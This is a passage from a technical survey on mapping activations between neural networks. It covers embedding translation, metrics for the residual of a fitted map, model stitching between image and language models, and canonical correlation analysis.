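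Training was unreliable. In a test on two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. Full training took one to seven days on a GPU.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar or better results with a linear map. The method has four steps:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and match the clusters by comparing how similar they are to one another within each model.
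2. Use the matched clusters as anchors for relative representations. Thirty repetitions make this more reliable.
3. Pair each source embedding with the average of the 50 target embeddings whose relative representations are closest, and fit a Procrustes rotation to these approximate pairs.
4. Apply the map, find new pairs and refit, many times over.

Averaging the successive rotations leaves a map that is close to a rotation. With about 26,000 embeddings from each model, it reached 96% to 100% top-1 accuracy on all 20 pairs, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. On the hardest pair for vec2vec, accuracy rose from 82% to 96%. Dar saw occasional failures on one pair, but these still reached about 90%. So a near-rotation is enough to map between these embedding models, and it can be found from the arrangement of the embeddings alone.

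Both studies fitted their main maps on questions and Wikipedia passages and tested them on the same kind of text. When Jha and colleagues applied their translators to medical records, top-1 accuracy on the 14 harder pairs fell to between 1% and 60%. Average cosine similarity barely reflected this drop. For translation from the GTR model to the E5 model, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, while average cosine similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Embeddings from one model share a large average vector, which raises every cosine, and the embeddings of medical records are probably also close together.

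Yang and Cao, in *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, identify the same weakness in embedding translators more generally. They derive a bound that explains why errors grow both on unfamiliar inputs and when one translation feeds into another.

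## Measuring the residual against the mapped prediction

The transport residual for one input, e = y − (xW + b), is a vector with one entry per target coordinate. Comparing maps requires reducing thousands of these vectors to a few numbers, and every way of doing this discards some information.

### Squared length and R²

The simplest summary of the residual e is its squared length ‖e‖², the sum of its squared entries. This depends on the scale of the target's activations. An error of length 5 would be large in LLaMA-3.1-8B but negligible in Gemma-3-12B, whose activations are thousands of times longer.

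R² removes the units by comparing the squared error with the target's variance:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖²) / (sum of ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²)

In the quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps, every target activation has squared length 4 and their mean is zero, so the denominator is 16. The three main methods give:

| Map | Residual on input 1 | Residual on input 3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
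| Rotation | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.875 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | (0, 0.4) | (−1, 0) | 0.855 |

Inputs 2 and 4 have the same residuals as inputs 1 and 3 with the signs reversed. The rotation therefore leaves a residual of length 1 on two of the four inputs, and its R² is 1 − 2/16. Ridge's squared errors add up to 2.32.

R² also depends on how varied the test inputs are. Suppose a map's average squared error is 1 on any kind of text. On varied text, where the target's variance is 10, R² is 0.9. On text about a single topic, where the variance is 2, R² is 0.5, although the map is just as accurate. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker's maps between three language models had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out neutral text, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts used to test concepts such as sentiment.

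### Why a perfect fit means little

Least squares scores 1 in the example because the data contain no noise. With real activations, a high score on the fitting data partly reflects how many free parameters the map has. Even if the target activations were pure noise, least squares with d source coordinates and n inputs would have an expected R² of about d/(n − 1) on those inputs. With 2,048 coordinates and 5,400 inputs, that is 0.38. On new inputs, the same map would have an R² of about −0.6, worse than always predicting the mean.

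The ridge map in the example shows a milder version of this. Its leave-one-out errors are 0.67 for inputs 1 and 2 and 1.33 for inputs 3 and 4, which lowers R² from 0.855 to 0.72.

### What a high held-out R² can hide

R² pools all the coordinates, so a few with high variance can dominate it. If one direction holds a share w of the target's variance, then

R² = w · (R² along that direction) + (1 − w) · (R² for everything else)

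Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's own activations instead of another network's, but explained variance is calculated the same way. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

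The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they are mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out cut the top component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Because dropping the first token doesn't work for every model, it is safer to also report R² after removing the top component from both the target activations and the predictions.

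Variance is also a poor guide to what the target network uses. Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Replacing the values along those directions with their averages did not visibly harm the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions preserved 99% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 29 to 269. A map could therefore have an R² of 0.99 and still lose most of the information the network uses to make its predictions.

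One remedy is to weight errors by their effect on the output, replacing ‖e‖² with eGeᵀ. The matrix G measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small change in each direction. Quemy found that pushing GPT-2's final activations along the eight most sensitive directions changed the output 50 times as much as pushing them the same distance along the eight directions with the highest variance. At a middle layer, G is harder to estimate because it must also account for all the later blocks. The alternative is to run the rest of the target network on the prediction.

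### Angles, single directions and scaled errors

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between y and ŷ, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. In the example it is zero for all three maps on every input, although the rotation and ridge maps both predict an activation half as long as the real one for input 3.

A large shared average also raises every cosine, as it did for the vec2vec embeddings. Suppose every target activation is a shared vector of length 10 plus its own perpendicular vector of length 1. Predicting the average for every input gives a cosine of 0.995 but predicts none of the differences between inputs. For a similar reason, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre their activations before computing any metric.

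Someone who wants to transfer a particular probe between the networks needs to know the error along that probe's direction. For a unit vector u, this error is e·u, and the R² along u compares the mean of (e·u)² with the target's variance along u. The rotation in the example has a pooled R² of 0.875, but its R² is 0.75 along the first target coordinate and 1 along the second. With infinitely many directions to choose from, some will look bad by chance, so it is best to choose which to test before seeing the errors.

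To judge whether one input's residual is unusual, one can scale it by how residuals normally vary. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (e − ē)C⁻¹(e − ē)ᵀ

where ē and C are the mean and covariance of the residuals on ordinary held-out inputs. The ridge map's leave-one-out residuals have variance 0.89 along the first target coordinate and 0.22 along the second. A new residual of (1, 0) therefore has D² = 1.1, while (0, 1), which is just as long, has D² = 4.5.

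D² gives little weight to common errors. If the map fails to predict some feature of the target on every input, C is large in that direction, so the failure adds little to D². D² is therefore useful for finding unusual inputs but misleading as a measure of how well the map works.

C is also hard to estimate. For a target with 3,584 coordinates, C has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than 3,584 inputs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. It scores the change from one layer to the next within a single model. The clearest anomalies were in low-variance coordinates, which contribute little to the plain squared length.

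### Five causes of a large residual

A large residual on new inputs can come from too little fitting data or too strong a regularization penalty, an input unlike the fitting data, a nonlinear relation between the networks, information the source network lacks, or a real difference in what the target network computes. A better map or a better choice of data could remove all of these causes except the last two, which are properties of the networks themselves.

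One way to check whether a map is poorly estimated is to refit it on a quarter, a half and all of the data and see whether the held-out R² is still rising. It rose a lot when Armstrong and colleagues used nine times as many prompts, so a large part of their residual at 600 prompts came from too little data rather than from the models. The penalty is too strong if lowering λ shrinks the errors on both the fitting data and the held-out data. In the example, ridge's entire residual disappears at λ = 0.

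The quantity h = x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵀ from the leave-one-out formula flags unusual inputs without requiring the target's activation. At λ = 2, the four inputs in the example have h of 0.4 or less. A new source activation of (0, 10) has h = 25, and the ridge map's prediction for it is a distance of 10 from the target's activation.

The held-out inputs closest to this one in the source's space can help explain a large residual. If their residuals are large too, the map is poor in that region. If theirs are small, something about this input needs explaining. If no close inputs exist, the map is extrapolating, and the remedy is to add inputs of that kind and refit. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on one domain usually had a negative R² on others, and that including the missing domain removed the problem.

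The remaining three causes are easiest to separate by extending the toy case from the section on nonlinear maps, where the source activation is (a, b) and each number is independently 1 or −1. Let c be a third number of the same kind that the source doesn't contain. With unlimited data, the R² of each map would be:

| Target activation | Linear map | Kernel map | Linear map from target to source |
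|---|---|---|---|
| (b, ab): same information, curved relation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a, b, c): information the source lacks | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (a, b, ab): something extra that the target computes | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

A kernel map predicts the target from how close x is to each fitting input, so it can fit nonlinear relationships. It can reproduce the product ab but not c. The reverse map is exact when the target keeps a and b alongside the product, but inexact when the product has replaced a.

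In a real network with 2,048 source coordinates and a few thousand inputs, a kernel map may fail to find a product that can be computed from the source, which makes the product look like missing information. If the kernel map improves the prediction, then a nonlinear function helps, but a lack of improvement doesn't prove that the relation is linear.

Armstrong and colleagues' linear maps left about half of the target's variance unexplained. A kernel map raised R² by only 0.05, and linear maps fitted separately on local neighbourhoods did no better than one global map, so curvature that a kernel can detect is not the main cause of the unexplained variance. The data don't show how much of the rest comes from too few prompts, missing information or different computation.

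Information that seems to be missing from the source may be elsewhere in it. Adding activations from neighbouring layers or earlier tokens to x tests this. If the residual shrinks, the source had the information in activations that the original map didn't use.

Attributing the residual to a difference in computation requires positive evidence as well as ruling out the other explanations. The residual should recur when the map is refitted on different data, and removing it from the target's activation should change the target's behavior. Otherwise, it could be noise that doesn't affect the target's behavior.

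### Cross-fitting and shuffled residuals

Residuals often serve as data for further analysis, such as training a classifier. Residuals on the fitting data are unsuitable for this because they are too small, and they are shrunk more for inputs with higher leverage h. A classifier trained on these shrunken residuals would then be applied to full-sized ones on new inputs.

Cross-fitting solves this by dividing the inputs into several folds. For each fold, one fits the map on the other folds and uses it to compute the residuals in that fold. Every input then has a residual from a map that was not fitted on it. For the final test set, the map can be fitted on all the training data.

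Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, tested whether a middle layer offers anything useful that the final layer doesn't. The networks they studied were trained on electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They compressed both layers to 200 principal components and used cross-fitting to fit a ridge map from the final layer to the middle one, keeping all recordings from the same person in the same fold. They then trained one classifier on the final layer alone and another on the final layer plus the residual.

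Adding the residual improved prediction in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. For the model CBraMod on a task about the N170 brain response, the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.75.

A classifier might do better just because it has more inputs, whatever they contain. To test this, Fu and colleagues shuffled the residuals among each person's recordings and retrained the classifier, repeating the process 20 times. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the residuals but breaks their match to individual recordings. For CBraMod on N170, shuffling lowered the AUC to 0.63, so the real residuals contained information specific to each recording.

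But CBraMod's final layer already contained most of this information before compression discarded it. When the classifier could use all 5,600 of the layer's original features, adding the 200-component residual raised the AUC by 0.012 instead of 0.096. With neither layer compressed, the gain was −0.002. Any map between language models that starts by reducing the source to its top principal components could lose information in the same way.

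In the uncompressed case, the real residual outperformed the shuffled one by 0.032, even though adding it brought no gain over the final layer alone. Thousands of meaningless columns hurt a classifier, which makes a shuffled residual a weak baseline, so a comparison with no residual is just as necessary.

Fu and colleagues also tried small nonlinear networks in place of the ridge map. In the three cases they tested, the networks predicted held-out activations worse than ridge did, with an R² of 0.46 to 0.76 compared with 0.57 to 0.80. The nonlinear maps may have overfitted, so this is weak evidence that the relation is linear.

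### Predicting one layer from another in the same network

Residuals are easier to interpret when the source and target are two layers of one model. Both layers then share a tokenizer, a width and a coordinate system, and the computation between them is known.

Let x be the residual stream at an earlier layer and y = x + δ the stream at a later one, where δ is everything the blocks in between have added. Write Δ for the matrix with one centred δ per row. The least-squares map is

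W = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(X + Δ) = I + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΔ

The identity matrix copies x forward, and the second term is the best linear prediction of δ from x. The residual is therefore the part of δ, the blocks' contribution, that x doesn't linearly predict. R² can be high even if x linearly predicts none of δ. In that case, if x has variance 9 and δ has variance 1, R² is 0.9.

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted such maps with ridge regression in Gemma 2 2B, using activations from 250,000 tokens. They measured R² separately along directions that sparse autoencoders had identified as features. When the target was layer 10, maps from one or four layers earlier predicted many features with an R² above 0.95. Fewer features reached this level over longer gaps or when the target was layer 20.

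They interpret a low R² as a sign that later layers have built the feature by nonlinear computation, but it could also mean that attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Their maps use only the source activation at the same token, so a feature copied from the previous word would have a low R² too. The published distributions leave out features with an R² of −1 or below, so they look somewhat better than they should.

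To separate a bad fit from a limit on linear maps in general, Szablewski and Masiak whiten the target and divide the R² by the highest value any linear map of the same rank could reach. They also estimate that about 2,200 of the 2,304 dimensions pass linearly between adjacent layers, and about 1,300 between layers ten apart.

To check whether the predicted activation works in place of the real one, they substituted it at five positions in each 256-token text. Over a gap of ten layers, the resulting increase in perplexity was 7.1% of the increase caused by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing is a lenient comparison, since almost any prediction would do better.

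Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on several layers of a model use much of their capacity to encode the same information carried forward between layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next, and trains the later layer's autoencoder only on the residual, rescaled to a standard size. It then adds the map's prediction back to rebuild the activation.

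In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE explained 78% to 86% of the activations' variance, while ordinary autoencoders explained 82% to 90%. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four selected layers, each rebuilt from the clean activation, the model predicted text better with ReSAE, so choosing by explained variance would have favored the method that harmed predictions more. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing layers one after another in a single run raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary autoencoders.

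Ordinary autoencoders, however, did better in Pythia when each could use only a few features at a time and the layers were replaced in sequence. They were also usually better at removing a spurious cue without harming the real task.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) prove in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* that training on residuals is equivalent to training on the original activations with a different measure of error. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works in many small steps, and predicted the activations at each recorded step from those at the previous one. The autoencoder trained on residuals explained 31% of the variance in the residuals and 47% of the variance in the activations. The ordinary autoencoder, trained on the activations, explained 18% and 58% respectively. Each was better at reconstructing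 what it was trained on, so neither figure alone shows which autoencoder describes the network better.

Adler and colleagues use a simpler prediction, the average output of an attention head over a large collection of text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head's output with its average left the loss unchanged, so the residual had no measurable function. Later in training, the same replacement raised the loss. By then, the residual reflected how the heads responded to the particular text, including by copying patterns from earlier in that text.

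### From a score to a z-score

A residual of length 18 means nothing until one knows what is normal for that map. The reference should be a set of ordinary inputs that played no part in fitting the map or choosing its settings. If s is the score for a new input, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the reference set, then

z = (s − m)/σ

If residual lengths have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, a length of 18 gives z = 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary input in 740 would score at least that high. Screening a million ordinary prompts for hidden behaviour at that threshold would produce about 1,350 false alarms.

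Residual lengths often have a long upper tail, which makes false alarms more common than a normal distribution would predict. Taking logarithms before computing the z-score can help. Reporting the share of reference inputs that score at least as high as the new input is more robust, though 1,000 reference inputs are too few to estimate a rate much below one in 1,000. The reference inputs should also match the new input in format and token position. Otherwise, a high z-score may only mean that the prompt ended with an unusual token.

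The score can also be based on an angle instead of a length. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures the angle between a prompt's activation and a reference direction, then scores how unlikely that angle is under a normal distribution fitted to ordinary prompts. This ranks prompts by z², so unusually small and unusually large angles count equally. For residuals, a large positive z is normally of more interest, but a very negative z can mean that a test input is nearly identical to one used for fitting.

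An input that is unusual at one layer is often unusual at the next, so adding scores across layers can overstate the evidence. If 16 layers all have z = 2 and are perfectly correlated, the sum of their squares is 64, although the evidence is no stronger than a single z of 2. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* combines its layer scores using their covariance, estimated with the Ledoit–Wolf method, which pulls noisy covariance estimates toward a simpler matrix.

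## Testing a map by running the target network on it: model stitching

R² weights each direction by its variance, but the target network may depend on directions that hardly vary. Model stitching tests a map by using it to join the first part of the source network to the second part of the target network, then measuring how well the combined network performs.

Write f for the source's layers up to the cut and g for the target's layers after it. The stitched network computes

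g(f(input)W + b)

Only W and b are trained. The weights in f and g stay frozen, because a trainable g might learn the task regardless of what f supplied. The same W applies to every token in a transformer, or to every image position in a convolutional network.

The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the target's own error. If the target misclassifies 7% of images and the stitched network 10%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A negative penalty means the target does better with the source's early layers than with its own.

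### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi, who introduced model stitching, found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places could feed the later layers of AlexNet, which classifies objects.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) applied model stitching to networks trained in different ways. One ResNet-18 (a common image network) learned from labelled CIFAR-10 images, and another learned its features without labels. The penalty was at most 3% at any layer. When the source was an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the joining layer wasn't learning the task by itself.

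In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched networks that differed only in their starting weights. In their worst result for ResNet-20, the stitched network kept 80% of the target's accuracy.

### What stitching adds to R²

Suppose a target's activation included 1,000 coordinates of random noise that its later layers ignored. No map could predict those coordinates, so R² would fall, but the stitched network would work as well as before. Bansal and colleagues use a similar example to criticise centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1.

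Stitching can also suggest which of two networks has the more useful activations. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the first network's accuracy rose. A symmetric score like CKA could only have shown that the two networks differed.

In theory, a small residual limits the penalty. If g never stretches the distance between two activations by more than a factor L, then a residual of length ‖e‖ changes the output by at most L‖e‖. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) uses the same condition to bound the stitched network's extra error by a measure related to CKA. L can be very large in a deep network, so running the network is usually more informative than the bound. The penalty can also be small when the residual is large.

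### Direct matching and task-loss matching

There are two main ways to fit the joining layer. Direct matching fits it to the target's activations, like the maps in earlier sections, and uses g only for the final test. Task-loss matching adjusts W and b by gradient descent so that g's outputs match either the true labels or the target's own output probabilities, known as soft labels.

Task-loss matching usually gives higher accuracy than direct matching. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-20, it worked nearly perfectly, while direct matching failed badly at several layers. But task-loss matching can succeed even when its map outputs activations that the target network never produces.

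The quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps shows how. Suppose the target's second part adds its two coordinates to get a score s, and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The real target activations give a score of 2 for inputs 1 and 4, and −2 for inputs 2 and 3. The correct answers are "yes" for the first pair and "no" for the second. Three maps all classify every input correctly:

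| W | Prediction for input 1 | Prediction for input 4 | Score for both | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[0, 1], [−2, 0]] | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| [[0.5, 0.5], [−1, −1]] | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| [[10, 10], [−20, −20]] | (20, 20) | (20, 20) | 40 | −180 |

The second map reproduces the target's output exactly on all four inputs, so training on soft labels does not favor the exact map over it. But the second map sends inputs 1 and 4 to the same point, even though they have different activations in the target.

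Training on true labels favours the third map, which raises the probability of the correct answer from 88% to almost 100% by producing activations 14 times as long as any real one.

Csiszárik and colleagues saw the same conflict in a real network. They started from the least-squares map and trained it further on the task, and the stitched network improved while R² fell. Least squares already maximises R² on the fitting data, so it could only fall on that data. Still, the result shows that a map can become more useful to the target network while predicting its activations less well.

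They also joined a network to itself and trained the joining layer to lower the CKA between its output and the real activations without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed.

### Stitching distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and used task-loss matching to stitch every ordered pair at every combination of blocks, including blocks at different depths. Accuracy was close to 90% whenever the source layer was at the same relative depth as the target layer or later, even when the two were far apart. They had expected each layer to work only in place of its counterpart or a close neighbour.

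This could be harmless, because a late layer still contains the image's class and the joining layer only has to pass that on. But Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the joining layer was "hacking" the target with unrealistic activations. They compared its outputs with the target's real activations, and the differences were usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

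In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence of unrealistic activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the target's ordinary activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector separated the outputs of task-loss matching from real activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from the identity map. With direct matching, the stitched network did well only when the detector classified the mapped activations as ordinary.

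They also ran two sanity checks on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers. A good similarity score should rate a layer as most similar to itself, and should also pick out its counterpart in a network trained from different starting weights. The table shows how often each score did so:

| Score | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
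| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Error of direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Guessing would find the counterpart 12.5% of the time among the ResNet's eight blocks and 8.3% among the transformer's twelve.

Some of task-loss matching's wrong rankings probably come from near-ties. If five layers can all be stitched with almost no loss of accuracy, small random differences determine which one ranks first, and the score can't be used to distinguish them.

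Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful as evidence against similarity. If a joining layer fails even when trained on the task, the two layers are probably incompatible. This inference holds only if the training is good enough. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck when W started from random values but worked consistently well when it started from the least-squares map.

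### Stitching networks that use different information

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested whether stitching can detect that two networks rely on different features. They made images of handwritten digits in which the background colour also revealed the digit. The source had learned to classify by colour and the target by shape. Task-loss matching gave higher accuracy than the target had alone, at every layer they tried.

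The source network might still have passed on some information about shape, so they removed the digits. They trained a source network on plain coloured images and stitched it into a classifier of greyscale digits, using the coloured images to train and test the joining layer. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with the digit classifier's 99% on real digits.

They then replaced the source activations with noise. Each class had one random vector, and each replacement activation was its class's vector plus more noise. When stitched into an ImageNet classifier before its first or second block, the noise gave under 5% accuracy. It gave 96.6% before the third block and 100% at every later point. The classifier's accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was 76.1%.

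Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If ten classes form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres, a linear map can send those centres to any ten points, including points that the target network assigns to the desired classes. This holds regardless of what caused the clusters. When Smith and colleagues added more noise and the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

The noise and plain-colour experiments show that accuracy after task-loss matching can be high even when the two networks have nothing in common except well-separated classes. These experiments differ from a normal stitching test, in which the target can already do the task, so they don't show that ordinary stitched networks succeed for the same reason.

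Smith and colleagues also dispute the use of stitching to decide which network is better. The colour network's early layers improved the shape network, and at some layers the reverse was also true, so by Bansal and colleagues' criterion each network would be better than the other.

### Matching the target's later layers

An intermediate option is to train the joining layer so that the target's later layers also produce close to their usual activations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call this functional latent alignment. They compare the stitched network's activations with the target's at the join and at every later layer except the output. At each layer, they divide the length of the difference by the length of the target's activation, then average over the layers.

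This should rule out solutions like (20, 20) in the example, but it doesn't stop the joining layer from using irrelevant cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour revealed the class. Neither network had been trained on such pixels, but the joining layer learned to use them under every training method, including functional latent alignment and direct matching.

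Direct matching is vulnerable because regression uses anything in the source's activation that helps predict the target's. If the source's activation contains a trace of the pixel, and the pixel reveals that the image shows a cat, the map can use that trace to predict the target's "cat" activation. Maps between language models could pick up accidental cues in the same way, for example if every positive review in the fitting data ended with an exclamation mark.

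Athanasiadis and colleagues got better results by changing the images used to fit the joining layer. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the source's activation nearly matched its activation for the original. They fitted the layer on these synthetic images and tested it on real ones. The target may respond very differently to a synthetic image and its original, but if its responses are similar, the map should still work.

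With this change, the joining layer relied far less on the coloured pixels, and often hardly at all. The method also separated networks that had looked similar under ordinary stitching. When the source had learned to classify by coloured pixels and the target by the image itself, agreement between the stitched network and the target quickly fell to chance at deeper layers, where ordinary stitching had produced high agreement with every training method.

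Training the joining layer with functional latent alignment gave about the same agreement as soft labels in most tests and more than direct matching. In one small vision transformer, however, direct matching was best at ignoring the pixels.

Fitting on synthetic images is also stricter than many uses of a map require. Two networks could be interchangeable on photographs but respond differently to adjusted noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of similarity, so they judged the methods by whether the results matched their expectations. They tested only image classifiers.

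### Replacing activations in a language model

For language models, the usual test replaces one of the target's activations with the map's prediction and measures how much its next-token probabilities change:

1. Run the source on a text and compute ŷ = xW + b at the chosen layer and token.
2. Run the target on the same text and save its next-token probabilities p.
3. Run the target again, replace its activation y with ŷ, and let the remaining blocks continue. Save the new probabilities q.
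4. Compute the KL divergence between p and q, weighting the tokens by p.

Both p and q come from the target, so the source can have a different vocabulary. The KL divergence, averaged over many texts, can also help choose between source models for one target.

Suppose that after "The film was a", the target gives "delight" a probability of 0.5, "bore" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2. With the mapped activation, these become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Treating the other tokens as one group, the KL divergence is

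0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) = 0.025

This number needs a baseline, such as replacing y with the target's average activation. If that gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.86, so the map's KL divergence is 97% lower than this baseline. A map fitted on shuffled pairs is another useful baseline.

Replacing only the last token's activation is a lenient test, because later blocks can still use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, which the target network processed itself. Replacing the activations at every position is stricter, but it requires a rule for matching tokens if the tokenizers differ.

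It is better to fit the map by direct matching and keep the KL divergence for testing. Training the map to minimise the KL divergence is task-loss matching with soft labels, so it brings back the risk of unrealistic activations. The risk may be smaller than for an image classifier, since a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten classes. But Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample shows that the KL divergence can be low even when activations differ greatly.

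### Decoding one model through another's output layer

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) stitches language models just before the output layer, the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token. It maps the source's final activation into the target's space and applies the target's output layer, which is the only part of the target used.

They fitted the maps with ridge regression on 4,000 examples, pairing tokens by where they ended in the text. The table gives the accuracy of some stitched models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options:

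| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

The stitched score follows the source's own score, as expected when the source does nearly all the computation. Gorbett and Jana describe this as strong models transferring to weak ones better than the reverse. The test is also fairly easy, because the map only has to preserve the choice between four letters.

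Writing whole answers was harder. Two language models graded the replies from 1 to 10. The 11 best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, while the larger models on their own mostly scored 6.5 to 7.1. Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically. This makes sense because a final activation mainly serves to predict the next token. If the source is about to write "delight" but the target's tokenizer starts that word with "del", the map has to change which token is predicted.

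Tokenizer overlap doesn't fully explain the scores, however. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 in one direction and 1.9 in the other, with the same overlap. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.8 when stitched into Llama-3-8B, although their tokenizers match completely.

Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. MMLU accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, in both directions. At the last block it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only in their final one or two layers.

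This conclusion is doubtful. The paper describes decoding the mapped activations through the target's output layer and doesn't mention running the target's remaining blocks first. Without those blocks, even the target's own middle activations would probably decode badly, so we could learn little about the map from a score of zero. Decoding the target's real middle activations in the same way would have been a simple control.

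The reported ridge residual of about 10⁻¹² at every layer doesn't help either. With 1.55 million token pairs and about 4,000 source coordinates, a linear map could not fit real activations that closely. The figure probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations, not the transport residual.

Other evidence suggests that middle layers can be linearly compatible. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) fitted ridge maps from the middle layers of several language models to Llama-3.2-3B. On held-out texts, recall@1 among 4,096 candidates was at least 90% for some models and at most 5% for the rest.

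Kim and colleagues excluded models that aligned poorly, then trained a shared space with an encoder and decoder for each remaining model. They inserted translated activations at the last token, halfway through another model, and ran its remaining blocks. They report that these blocks could use the activations to predict the next token without any training for that purpose. Because the poorly aligned models had been excluded, this result may not extend to an arbitrary pair.

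## What CCA and CKA measure, and how they differ from a fitted map

Many papers compare two networks with a single similarity score instead of a fitted map, most commonly canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both scores use the same paired activations X and Y as a fitted map, and neither requires running the target network on anything new. But a high score doesn't guarantee a good map, and CKA can be well below 1 even when an exact linear map exists.

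### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weighted sum of the source's coordinates and a weighted sum of the target's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the narrower network has dimensions.

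Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to find all the pairs at once. With row vectors, the steps are:

1. Centre and whiten both sets of activations, so that every direction has variance 1.
2. Compute the covariance between the whitened source and target coordinates, C_X^(−1/2) · C_XY · C_Y^(−1/2), where C_XY is the covariance between the original ones.
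3. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix. The singular values are the canonical correlations.
4. Average them, or average their squares, to get one score.

The whiten, rotate, recolour map begins in the same way, but it keeps the rotation from step 3 instead of the singular values, which are all the CCA score uses.

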